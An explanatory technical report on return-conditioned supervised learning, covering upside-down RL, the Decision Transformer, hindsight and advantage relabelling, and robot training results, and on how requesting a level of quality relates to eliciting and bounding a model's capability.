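# Return-conditioned supervised learning as a way to elicit a model's capability

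## What it means to ask a model for a level of quality

Return-conditioned supervised learning trains a model to act using recorded attempts at a task, each labeled with how well it went. After training, a user can ask the model for an attempt of a chosen quality.

Suppose the task is a video game with a final score from 0 to 100, and a researcher has ten thousand recorded games. A few come from experts, most from middling players, and some from first-time players. The researcher labels each game with its final score and trains a model to predict each move from the state of the game and that score. A new game has no final score yet, so the researcher enters 90. If training went well, the model plays roughly as people did in the recorded games that scored 90, and finishes with a score near 90. If the researcher enters 40 instead, the model should play worse.

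A *trajectory* is the record of one game, including what the player saw and did and the points that followed. The points at a single step are the *reward*, and the sum of the rewards is the *return*, which in this game is the final score. The *return-to-go* is the sum of the rewards still to come, so a player who has 60 points and finishes with 90 has a return-to-go of 30. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The trained model is a family of policies, since each number in the slot can produce a different rule. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the recordings, here the whole mixture of players. The number the researcher puts in is the *requested level*, and the average return the model then obtains over many games is the *achieved level*.

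Supervised learning needs examples paired with the right answer, and training reduces the difference between the model's output and that answer. In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and receives rewards, but it isn't told which action would have been best. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) described this as the difference between error signals and evaluation signals. They also quoted what Barto and Dietterich wrote in 2004 about turning a reinforcement learning problem completely into a supervised one: "In general, there is no way to do this."

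Return conditioning gets round the difficulty by training the model to predict what a player did, given the score that player went on to get. A move from a game that ended on 35 is a poor guide to what one should do, but it is a valid example of what someone did before scoring 35. Every recorded game, however bad, can therefore be used for training. This makes the method a natural candidate for *offline reinforcement learning*, which means learning to act well from a fixed set of recorded trajectories with no new trials.

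### The return becomes an input

The idea dates from December 2019. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, started from the observation that reinforcement learning methods usually learn to predict rewards and then turn the predictions into actions. He made the reward an input instead. His model receives commands such as "get so much reward within so much time" and learns to map them to actions. The training examples come from its own past, because any stretch of behaviour is an example of obeying whatever command it happened to fulfil. One trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples this way, one for each pair of start and end times. (Hindsight experience replay, a 2017 technique, had already relabelled failed attempts with the goals they did reach.)

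Srivastava and Schmidhuber were among the co-authors of the companion paper, which gives the method its plainest mathematical form. Write $s$ for the situation, $a$ for an action, $R$ for the return over the coming steps and $d$ for the return that someone requests. The model estimates

$$P(A = a \mid S = s,\; R = d),$$

the probability that the recorded player took action $a$, given the situation and given that the return turned out to be $d$. With few enough situations one could get this by counting. If 50 recorded games pass through a certain position and end on 90, and in 40 of them the player went left, then a request for 90 makes the model go left with probability 0.8.

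Srivastava and colleagues describe a toy world with four states. From the starting state, one action earns 2 points and leads to a state where the only move loses 1 point. The other action earns 1 point and ends the attempt. If the request is for 2 points in one step, the first action is correct, and if it is for 1 point in one step, the second is correct. If the request is for 1 point in two steps, the first action is correct again, because the loss that follows brings the total down to 1. A request therefore specifies an outcome over a period of time, and a lower request need not mean worse play at every step.

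Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, proposed nearly the same design in the same month. They viewed data from a mediocre player as optimal supervision for playing at a mediocre level. They tried two labels, the return and the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual result from that situation. Both 2019 projects let the model keep playing and learn from its new games. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 model that reads the whole history of an attempt, applied the idea to fixed datasets. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, gave this family of methods its current name.

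Schmidhuber also proposed a second kind of command, for *more than* a given reward. To train it, he relabels a past stretch of behaviour with half, three quarters or seven eighths of the reward it earned, and switches on an extra input that means "more than this". A game that ended on 90 then becomes an example of scoring more than 45. Whether it makes sense to ask for exactly 90 or more than 90 depends on the purpose of the request.

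### Three uses of a request

The researcher with the video game may only want the best play available. Asking for 90 is then a means to that end, and the researcher can ask for 97, or even an absurd figure like 500, if that works better. Schmidhuber explicitly allowed for this when he suggested, among other things, requesting twice the highest reward so far.

A different researcher wants a practice opponent for beginners, so a model that wins every game is useless for that purpose. This researcher needs a model that plays at a level of 40 when asked for 40.

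A researcher may also request a level of quality to find out how good the model is. They condition the model on the highest sensible return and take the quality of its output as a measure of its ability.

Each of these purposes has a different standard of success, but they are easy to confuse because all of them involve entering a number and letting the model play. Srivastava and colleagues noted part of this difference when they wrote that a successful agent in traditional reinforcement learning obtains the best expected return, whereas a successful agent from the upside-down perspective follows a large variety of commands correctly. They left open how to combine the two.

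Excellent play from a model does not show that it can play at a requested level. Suppose a researcher trains a model on only the hundred best games in a dataset. The model scores 88 when asked for 90, but it also scores 88 when asked for 40, because no game in its training data had a score of 40 and the scores it was conditioned on hardly varied. Anyone who tested only the request for 90 would wrongly conclude that the requested score controls how well the model plays.

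In their 2019 experiments, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the best trajectories so far in the training memory to push learning towards high returns. They warned that the finished agent might not reliably follow requests for low returns. They therefore tested whether their agents responded to the requested return or had just learned one good policy, which good scores alone could not show. For an agent trained on a simulated moon-landing task, they requested a range of returns and averaged 100 attempts at each. Requested and obtained returns correlated at about 0.98, so this agent did respond to the request, although most of its later training had used attempts close to the maximum. Some other agents did not produce very low returns on request.

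A model can also come close to the values requested of it and still perform poorly. Kumar and colleagues compared return-labelled and advantage-labelled policies on benchmarks, and separately checked whether the policies obtained the requested values. The advantage-labelled version did substantially better on every benchmark task, yet both versions came reasonably close to their targets. This check was fairly easy to pass, since the targets came from a distribution that training had fitted to the model's own recent results. When trained on a fixed dataset from a half-trained policy, the return-labelled version performed about as well as plain imitation of that policy, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped that requesting a high return would elicit the best behavior in the data.

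What about using a request to find out what the model can do? A small example from Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows how far the answer can fall short. Take a machine with two levers. One pays out with probability 0.495, the other with probability 0.505. The recorded players pulled each lever half the time and so won half the time. Now train a model on these records without any error and ask it for a win. Among the winning pulls, 50.5% were on the better lever, so the model pulls that lever with probability 0.505. Its success rate is

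$$0.495 \times 0.495 + 0.505 \times 0.505 = 0.50005.$$

The players averaged 0.5. Always pulling the better lever would average 0.505, and that policy is easy to learn with enough records. Asking the model for success closes 1% of the gap between these two averages.

The same model can win at a higher rate than 0.50005 under the same request, without new data. It already gives the better lever a slightly higher probability, so it would win at a rate of 0.505 if the researcher always took the likelier lever instead of drawing levers in proportion to their probabilities. This shortcut does not always work. If the recorded players had pulled the worse lever nine times in ten, that lever would still be the likelier one under a request for success. But the example shows that the result depends on how the researcher runs the model as well as on the request.

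### Capability, elicitation and bounds

Because of that dependence, *capability* needs a careful definition. Here it means the best performance that a stated set of methods can get out of a model on a task. *Elicitation* is any procedure that aims to make a model show its capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* counts everything from carefully crafted prompts to access to external tools as elicitation. For a return-conditioned model, the methods would include setting the requested number, choosing how to pick a move from the model's probabilities, and perhaps training the model further.

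What counts as a capability depends largely on the "stated set of methods". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI systems, treats a capability claim that doesn't describe how the capability was elicited as only a claim about a testing configuration. If the methods include unlimited further training, "capability" no longer describes the model at hand, since nearly any large network could learn the game eventually. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training.

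That paper's own definition is also stricter in that it counts a capability as present only if average performance over a range of similar questions and prompts stays well above a baseline. A model that plays very well at a request of 90 but badly at 89 and 91 would have the capability under the best-performance definition and might well lack it under the averaging one. The best-performance definition suits the question of what a request can bring out, but a result that depends on one exact number should carry a warning.

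Suppose the highest request gets an average of 72 out of the model. This gives a lower bound on capability, since the model can do at least this well, but it isn't by itself evidence of an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that this asymmetry holds for AI testing generally. A success shows that a model can do tasks like those in the test, but after a failure, better prompts, more training or different surrounding software might still produce a success. No principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has reached its best. People have sometimes drawn out latent capabilities long after a model's release, as the abstract of *The Elicitation Game* notes.

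A lower bound can apply to the model's best score or to its average. One game that ends on 90 shows that a score of 90 is possible, but not that the model averages 90, especially if the game involves dice. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes possible scores from average scores and points out that only the average requires large samples. It uses "upper bound" for the best performance that testers reach. This report calls that figure a lower bound, because someone else may later reach a better one.

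Some researchers argue that evaluations can also give an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. This is less demanding than bounding everything the model could ever do, since the models and the setting are fixed. Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse, testers need only worry about what human attackers could elicit, so a team that reliably did better than the attackers could in principle rule out a danger. Both arguments need a reason to think that the testers' methods were at least as good as any that will matter later. In the video game, a score of 72 is an upper bound only if there is such a reason, for instance a proof that no sequence of moves earns more.

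## Grading the data and relabelling it in hindsight

The researcher with ten thousand recorded games used each game's final score as its label. Many datasets have no such score, and those that do can be labelled in several ways. The choice of label matters because a model can only respond to differences that the labels mark. If good and bad attempts have the same label, a user can't use it to request only the good ones.

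### From missed goals to return labels

Hindsight relabelling was first used with goals, and only later with scores. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, explained it with a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. But the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the attempt is a good example of how to hit that spot.

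In their procedure, the model receives a goal as part of its input and makes an attempt. The computer stores every step of the attempt with the intended goal and the reward, which is −1 for each step on which the goal is still unmet. Then it picks a goal that the attempt did reach, such as the place where the puck stopped, recalculates the rewards for that goal, and stores the steps again with the new goal and rewards. Training uses both copies. Swapping the goal is legitimate because the original goal affected which actions the model chose, but not what those actions did to the puck.

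The clearest test was a puzzle in which the model flips one bit at a time to turn a random string of bits into a target string. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so an untrained model almost never reaches the target and gets only rewards of −1. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested three simulated robot-arm tasks (pushing, sliding and lifting an object to a given position). The algorithm they used solved none of these without relabelling and solved all of them almost perfectly with it.

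"Hindsight Experience Replay" also compared ways to pick the substitute goal. Using four or eight states per step that the model reached later in the same attempt worked best, and using states from anywhere in the training history worked worst. We would expect this if a label helps when it describes something the action led to.

Swapping goals requires some knowledge of the task. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) says the 2017 method assumes that each goal has a yes-or-no reward and that some function gives, for any state, the goal which that state achieves. For a puck, the function returns its position. For a return, it is even simpler, since it only adds up the rewards. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that groups both cases as hindsight information matching, in which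 the model learns to produce attempts that match some fact about the future, such as a final position or a total reward.

Hindsight experience replay passes the relabelled steps to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which estimates how valuable each action is. Return-conditioned supervised learning instead trains the model to imitate the relabelled actions, without estimating their value.

### What to write on the label

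Take an attempt with three steps and rewards of 1, 0 and 3. The raw return is 4, and a researcher who uses it as the label writes 4 on every step. In symbols, the return-to-go at step $t$ is

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'},$$

so the labels are $1+0+3=4$, then $0+3=3$, then $3$.

The raw return is easy to understand and needs just one number per attempt, but it credits late actions with points earned earlier. A player who goes from 60 to 90 and a player who goes from 85 to 90 get the same label for their last few moves, although the first gained far more from them. Return-to-go separates the two, but it depends on how much time is left, because 3 more points may be excellent with one step remaining and dismal with a hundred. Some researchers therefore use the average reward per remaining step, which is about 1.33, 1.5 and 3 in the example.

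Computing either label requires a complete record of the rest of the attempt. In *ACT*, Gao, Wu and colleagues cut recorded trajectories into pieces of 50 or 15 steps and found that the Decision Transformer, which conditions on return-to-go, performed much worse. Real logs often have similar gaps.

Success-or-failure labels are the easiest to collect. People can often agree on whether a robot folded the shirt when they would not agree on a score out of 100, and with only two levels, each level has plenty of examples. However, these labels don't distinguish a narrow success from a brilliant one, and nobody can request an intermediate level of performance. A single label on a long attempt also applies to every step, whether or not that step was good. In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) criticize this in the training of language agents, where one late error can turn twenty sensible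 actions into examples of failure.

The advantage, which Kumar and colleagues tried as a label in 2019, is an attempt to grade each action on its own:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the average return-to-go from situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average return-to-go after taking action $a$ there. Suppose that players in the three situations of the example go on to earn 2, 3 and 2 points on average. To estimate an action's advantage, one can add its reward to the value of the next situation and subtract the value of the present one:

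$$1+3-2=2, \qquad 0+2-3=-1, \qquad 3+0-2=1.$$

The middle action looks like a mistake, because it earned nothing and left the player in a worse position. But its return-to-go label was 3, the same as the label for the good action after it.

One can also subtract the present value from the return-to-go, which gives 2, 0 and 1. The middle action now looks average because the strong finish made up for it. Gao and colleagues use a setting that interpolates between these two calculations. The one-step label depends heavily on the estimated values, while the label that looks all the way to the end includes the effects of everything that happened later, including luck. The one-step version has the practical advantage of working on fragments.

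The main drawback of advantage labels is that they require training a value model first, and its errors carry over into the labels. The labels also depend on whose play sets the expectation. A decent move has a positive advantage when compared with the average play in the data, but can have a negative one when compared with the best play. The method in *ACT* allows either standard, or something in between.

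If a task has no built-in reward, a person or another model has to supply the score. These graders can consider qualities that no automatic score measures, such as whether a folded shirt looks neat. But graders disagree with each other and with their own earlier grades, and this noise affects requests in much the same way as luck does.

### Scaling and ranking

Models usually train better on labels in a fixed range, so a researcher will want to rescale the returns. Suppose five attempts have returns of 5, 9, 9, 12 and 40. One option is to scale them linearly so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which turns 12 into $(12-5)/(40-5)=0.2$. Another is to use each attempt's quantile rank, which is the share of the other attempts it beats, counting a tie as half a win.

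| Return | Scaled from minimum to maximum | Quantile rank |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.375 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 |

The return of 12 looks poor when scaled, but it ranks second of the five. Both descriptions are correct, and which is more useful depends largely on where the 40 came from. If a much better player achieved it, the large gap is real information that ranking discards. If it was a fluke or a recording error, one attempt has pushed all the others into the bottom fifth of the scale. Had the best return been 13 instead, the scaled label for 12 would have risen to 0.875, while its rank would have stayed at 0.75.

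A rank is also relative to the dataset. Adding five attempts by stronger players, all with returns above 40, lowers the rank of the attempt that returned 12 from 0.75 to 0.33, because it now beats three of nine others instead of three of four. Similarly, "top 10 percent" in a dataset of beginners means a good beginner. Two models trained on different datasets can therefore receive the same requested rank and correctly play at very different levels. Without a table that converts each rank back into a return, the results will be hard to interpret later.

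### Bins, rare top levels and ties

Many researchers sort the labels into bins, so that the model receives one of ten levels rather than a precise number. Equal-width bins can work very badly on lopsided data. In the example, five equal bins between 5 and 40 would hold three, one, none, none and one of the attempts, so a request for the third or fourth level would match no attempts. Bins with equal numbers of attempts avoid empty levels but have the same problems as ranks.

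More bins allow finer requests but leave fewer examples for each. Ten thousand games split into ten equal-count bins give a thousand games per bin. A hundred bins would hold a hundred games each, and if the game has fifty different starting positions, the top bin would hold about two games for each position. The important quantity is coverage, which is how often the data contain the requested level from the current situation. Coverage can be very poor even when the bin holds many games in total.

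The top levels are usually the ones people want and also the rarest. A researcher can merge them to get more examples, but the merged label then stands for a lower average return. If the attempts with returns of 12 and 40 share a "best" bin, its average is 26, and requesting "best" means requesting a mixture of the two kinds of play. I don't think there is a general rule for how much to merge, but it is sensible to count the examples behind the top label before making claims about it.

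Ties also need a rule. If 30% of the recorded players reach a game's maximum score of 100, the dataset has no distinct "top 10 percent". Breaking the ties at random would put a third of the perfect games in the top tenth and the rest below it, which teaches the model that the label makes no difference. Giving all the perfect games the same rank is more accurate, but that rank is 0.85 (they beat 70% of the games and tie with the rest), so a request for 0.95 matches nothing in the data. The best solution is often to rank tied games by a second criterion the researcher cares about, such as speed.

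### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Pooling several tasks can ruin labels that work well on each task separately. Suppose the dataset has a hundred attempts at an easy level of the game, with scores from 70 to 100, and a hundred at a hard level, with scores from 10 to 50. If the researcher labels the top half of the pool as good, every attempt at the easy level gets labelled good and every attempt at the hard level gets labelled bad, so the label shows only which level was played. On the hard level, scores of 10 and 50 get the same label, so the model can't learn from it what distinguishes them. A request for good play on the hard level then combines a level and a label that never appeared together in training.

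The usual remedy is to grade each attempt against others at the same task. Chakrabarti and Indurthi compare returns only within a task, and they compare actions only when the agent took them from the same observed state. An action without a match gets no credit or blame from this second comparison. Advantage labels make a similar correction because they subtract the expected return from a situation, which is lower on a hard task.

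Grading within tasks means that the top label no longer stands for a common standard. If every attempt at a task failed, the least bad failure still gets the top label. A researcher can prevent this by also requiring a minimum absolute score.

### Advantage labels on working robots

The robotics company Physical Intelligence had to make most of these choices for $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a vision-language-action model that it published in late 2025 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Its training method, RECAP, adds a short text to the input before the model produces an action, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

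To label the data, people first judge whether each attempt succeeded. Each time step subtracts one point from the return and a failure subtracts a large penalty, so faster successes have higher returns. The team trains a separate model to predict the return-to-go, divided into 201 bins, from the images and the instruction. They then estimate the advantage of each recorded action, looking 50 steps ahead in the later stages of training, and mark the action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold.

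To handle tasks of different lengths, Amin and colleagues divided the values by the length of the longest attempt at each task and set a separate threshold for each one. In the first stage of training, which used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, they aimed to label about 30% of actions positive. (The main text describes this cut-off as a percentile of the predicted values, while the appendix describes it as a share of the advantages.) For the robot's own later attempts, the share was generally about 40%. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they cut it to about 10% because the demonstrations had produced a robot that was reliable but slow.

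The team assigned some labels by rule instead of calculating them. Whenever a human operator took over to correct the robot, the team marked the operator's actions as positive. It did the same for all the demonstrations in the stage that adapted the model to a particular task. These labels therefore depend on who acted, not on how well the action went. The team justifies the rule for corrections by assuming that experts always correct well, but admits that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

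After each batch of attempts, the team retrained the value model on all the data for the task, recalculated the labels and retrained the policy. An action labelled positive in one round could therefore lose that label in the next, once the robot's usual performance had improved. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, points out that working in batches also lets people test the robot independently between updates.

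The company reports that learning from its own attempts more than doubled the model's successful completions per hour on espresso making and on folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every main task except varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised hourly completions by 50%. Box assembly got worse after one round before it reached twice its original rate. In a stricter test, where the shirt's collar had to end up facing upwards, two rounds of 600 attempts led to 97% success.

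It is harder to say how much of this is due to the label, since the final model also had more data. On T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues used the same data with two other training methods, one of which gives more weight to actions with a high advantage instead of labelling them. Both did far worse than RECAP, but they also started from a model whose earlier training had not included the advantage label, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the final training step. The researchers requested positive advantage in all the main tests, so the results don't show whether requesting negative advantage would produce worse work.

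### Relabelling the instruction

A failed robot attempt can also get a new instruction instead of a new grade. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is told to put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape there instead. The attempt fails at the original task but succeeds at "put the tape in the bowl". Finding the new instruction is difficult because no sensor can detect which instruction an attempt has satisfied, whereas a puck's position can be measured directly.

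Xu and colleagues use a vision-language model to relabel failed attempts. The model takes a video of one failed attempt and a list of the objects in the scene, then writes an instruction that fits what the robot did. It can also output that the robot did nothing of interest. The researchers then query the model again to grade every attempt in the same group against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for unclear cases. Removing the object list, the "nothing" option or the 0.5 grade made the method less effective.

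The robot then learns from both the original and the new instructions using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares a group of attempts at the same instruction and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt in a group fails, ordinary GRPO can't learn from that group. Relabelling makes many of these groups usable. In simulation, training runs with relabelling could use 70–80% of the groups, compared with 20–40% without it, and in 6 training steps they reached the level of performance that ordinary GRPO reached in about 30.

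On a real robot arm, the team tested the green container task, which the initial model always failed. After 160 attempts, the version with relabelling succeeded 56% of the time and ordinary GRPO 22%. This is only one task, so the size of the gap may differ on others. A simulated task gives better evidence that the content of the new labels matters. In that task, the robot at first never managed to close a microwave, but it reached 94% success with relabelling. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions among the groups and kept everything else the same, success was 0%.

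These results come from reinforcement learning on relabelled attempts, and they may not hold for a method that imitates those attempts. Xu and colleagues also adapted an earlier technique that does imitate them. After 20 training steps on one set of simulated tasks, it reached 1.5% success, compared with 22.8% for ordinary GRPO and 29.1% for their own method. The run was short and the adapted technique was a rival to their own, but the result suggests that a correct label doesn't necessarily make a failed attempt worth imitating.

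## Training the model and requesting a level

Once every recorded step has a label, training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the actions that the recorded players took, given the situation and the return-to-go. The quantity that training reduces is the *loss*:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)}, \hat{R}_t^{(i)}\right)$$

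Here $\theta$ is the set of numbers in the model that training can change, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, \hat{R})$ is the probability the model assigns to action $a$ in situation $s$ when the return-to-go is $\hat{R}$. The index $i$ runs over the $n$ trajectories, and $t$ runs over the $T_i$ steps of trajectory $i$. $N$ is the total number of steps, so the loss is an average per step. The minus sign makes the loss zero or positive, since the logarithm of a probability is never above zero.

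If the model gave the recorded move a probability of 0.8, that step adds $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$ to the sum. If it gave the move a probability of 0.1, the step adds 2.30. The return is used only as an input to the model, so a move from a game that ended on 35 counts as much as a move from a game that ended on 90.

In the earlier counting example, the player went left in 40 of 50 games. If the model goes left with probability $p$, these games add $-40\log p - 10\log(1-p)$ to the sum, which is smallest at $p = 0.8$. Perfect training therefore gives the same answer as counting. Most positions appear in too few games for counting to be reliable, so a neural network is useful because it can also draw on similar positions and similar returns.

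When the actions are continuous, such as the force at a robot's joint, many researchers instead use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. This amounts to the same loss if the model's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width. But if half the players swerved left around an obstacle and half swerved right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is to go straight ahead. One remedy is to divide the range of actions into discrete options. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) found in *RvS* that discrete options matched or beat a bell curve on a suite of goal-reaching tasks.

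### The Decision Transformer

The best-known model of this kind is the one that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built from a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A transformer predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Chen and colleagues wrote each trajectory as the sequence

$$(\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T),$$

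in which each item is a *token*. After each state token the model predicts the action, using only the tokens up to that point. The return-to-go comes before the action so that it can influence the prediction. The team also tried training the model to predict states and returns, but this didn't improve its performance.

The model's *context window* holds only the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens. $K$ was 20 for most of the simulated robots and 30 or 50 for Atari video games. Cutting the window to a single step reduced the score in Breakout from 267.5 to 73.9 and in Pong from 106.1 to 2.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100, even though the current state should in principle be enough to choose a move in these tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recordings mix many policies and that the recent history helps the model identify which one produced the actions. On the simulated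 robots, windows of 5, 20 and 100 steps gave similar results.

During training, the return-to-go comes from the record. At run time the attempt hasn't finished, so the user supplies the first value as a request, and after each step the program subtracts the reward just received:

$$\hat{R}_{t+1} = \hat{R}_t - r_t.$$

Suppose a game lasts three moves and the user requests 10 points.

| Step | Return-to-go given to the model | Reward received | Return-to-go left over |
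|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 7 − 5 = 2 |

At the third step the model's input is $(10, s_1, a_1, 6, s_2, a_2, 7, s_3)$. With a window of two steps, the first three tokens would drop out. Losing a point on the second move raised the return-to-go from 6 to 7, because the model then needed 7 more points to reach the requested 10. The attempt earned $4 - 1 + 5 = 8$ points, so the return-to-go at the end is 2, the shortfall from the request.

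The subtraction keeps the inputs consistent with the training labels, which also fall by the reward at each step. Without it, the model would still receive a request for 10 points on the last move, however many it had already earned. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this update as closed-loop control, since the model chooses each action based on what has happened so far instead of planning them all at the start.

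However, the subtraction doesn't ensure that the remaining request is possible. After a bad start, the return-to-go may be more than any recorded player earned from that position. If the model scores more than was requested, the return-to-go becomes negative, which never happens in the training data for a game where nobody can lose points.

The program must also receive each reward as it arrives. If people grade a folded shirt only after the robot has finished, there is nothing to subtract during the attempt, so the request stays the same throughout. The request also stays the same when it is a label such as "success" or "top tenth", which describes a whole attempt.

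### Imitating only the best attempts

Instead of labeling ten thousand recorded games with their returns, a researcher could train a model to imitate only the best thousand. This is simpler, and it produces good play if those games are good. For someone who just wants a high score, return conditioning is worth the extra work only if it produces better play than this.

Chen and colleagues made this comparison using the best 10%, 25% and 40% of the data. They also compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-based method. CQL estimates the return from each action and favors actions with high estimates, but it is designed to keep estimates low for actions the data don't support.

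| Task | Decision Transformer | Imitating the best attempts | Imitating all attempts | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots (average of eight datasets) | 56.1 | 56.7 | 39.5 | 43.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 138.9 | 211.1 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 | 111.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 104.2 |
| Key-to-Door (success rate) | 94.6% | 95.1% | 1.6% | 13.3% |

For the robots, 100 is the score of an expert policy. "The best attempts" are the top tenth of the data, except in Key-to-Door, where they are all the successful ones. In that task the agent has to pick up a key in the first room to get a reward at a door in the third, and the recordings came from 10,000 attempts with random moves.

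On the robots and in Key-to-Door, return conditioning was no better than imitating the best attempts, but in the Atari games it was much better. The Atari datasets had only about 500,000 steps per game, so imitating the best tenth left little data to learn from, while the Decision Transformer could use the whole dataset. Results varied a lot between training runs (the figure for Breakout is 267.5 ± 97.5 over three runs), but this variation is too small to explain the gaps in Breakout and Pong.

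Chen and colleagues called imitating the top trajectories an unrealistic method, because one can find the best percentage to imitate only by testing the trained models. This objection is fair, but it also applies to their own Atari results, for which they used trial runs to help choose among requests for one, three and five times the best recorded return.

A much larger experiment gives a stronger reason to keep the bad games. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one model on 41 Atari games, using 4.1 billion steps from every stage of other agents' training. When they kept only the top tenth of trajectories for each game, plain imitation improved but the return-conditioned model got worse. The return-conditioned model trained on all the data also beat imitation of the top tenth. Poor play is more varied than expert play, and Lee and colleagues argue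 that it may help a model learn how the games work and what bad decisions lead to. Their largest model, trained only once because of the cost, reached 126% of human performance across the games, compared with 101% for the training data.

### Later comparisons with value-based methods

In the 2021 comparison, where the Decision Transformer beat CQL on the simulated robots, Chen and colleagues took CQL's scores from its original paper. When Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on a corrected version of the datasets, it averaged 63.0 over twelve robot datasets, against 57.0 for the Decision Transformer and 56.2 for imitating the top tenth of trajectories. Part of CQL's lead came from datasets of random behavior, on which it did particularly well.

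Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that the answer depends on when the rewards arrive. With rewards at every step, CQL averaged 83.6 on the robot tasks and the Decision Transformer 77.5. The researchers then moved all of each trajectory's reward to its last step, leaving the states and actions unchanged. CQL's average fell to 40.8, while the Decision Transformer's fell only to 76.6.

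A likely reason is that CQL has to pass information about a late reward back through every earlier step, whereas a return label gives each step the total directly. The test may be somewhat unfair to CQL, which assumes that a reward depends only on the current state and action. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that a reward summing up the whole past can break this assumption.

They also varied the amount of good data. CQL reached its best score when trained on about the top 5% of the dataset by return, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding worse trajectories sometimes harmed CQL and badly harmed plain imitation, but never harmed the Decision Transformer. This fits the idea that the return label keeps good and bad attempts apart.

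### Network size and the choice of label

In 2019, Kumar and colleagues' experiments with return labels on a fixed dataset had done no better than plain imitation, so the 2021 results may have been due to the transformer. Emmons and colleagues tested this with a much simpler network, which had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each and took only the current state joined to the label as input. Their label was the average reward over the remaining steps, dividing by the maximum length of an attempt so that the steps lost to an early ending counted as zeros.

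This network averaged 54.7 on the twelve robot datasets, close to the Decision Transformer's 57.0. These tasks therefore didn't require a transformer, but network size mattered. The best networks were generally larger than those researchers use for standard reinforcement learning or imitation. Emmons and colleagues point out that a return-conditioned model has to represent a different policy for every request, including requests for poor performance, so it has more to learn than a model with one policy.

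Larger networks can also memorize a small dataset. *Dropout*, which discourages this by switching off random parts of the network during training, helped on one small set of human demonstrations and hurt on two other datasets. The loss on trajectories held back from training was an unreliable guide for choosing such settings. On simulated kitchen tasks, settings with nearly identical held-back losses produced returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4. The loss averages over every label in the data, but the user may care about only one.

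The choice of label made an even larger difference. In the kitchen tasks, a robot arm must do several things, such as opening a microwave. The network scored 1.0 out of 100 when the label was average reward and 54.0 when it was a state with all the subtasks complete. Imitation with no label scored 51.5, so the reward label was much worse than using no label. In a set of mazes, the network scored 53.5 with the goal's location as the label and 25.6 with average reward.

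*Offline RL made easier* (Emmons, Eysenbach and Levine, 2022), a summary of this work, suggests that locations work well as labels in a maze because similar actions lead to nearby places. The network can then use attempts that ended near the goal as well as those that reached it. A total reward doesn't contain this information. But a goal label requires someone to know what earns the reward, which isn't always possible. For elicitation, the kitchen result means that a poor score at the highest requested return may be due to the label, since the same network with the same recordings did much better with a different label.

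How the return enters the network also matters. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that the Decision Transformer receives more returns than it needs. Two successive returns-to-go differ by the reward that came between them, so the whole history of returns-to-go is equivalent to the latest one plus the past rewards. If the observations and actions already contain everything relevant about the past, the past rewards add no useful information.

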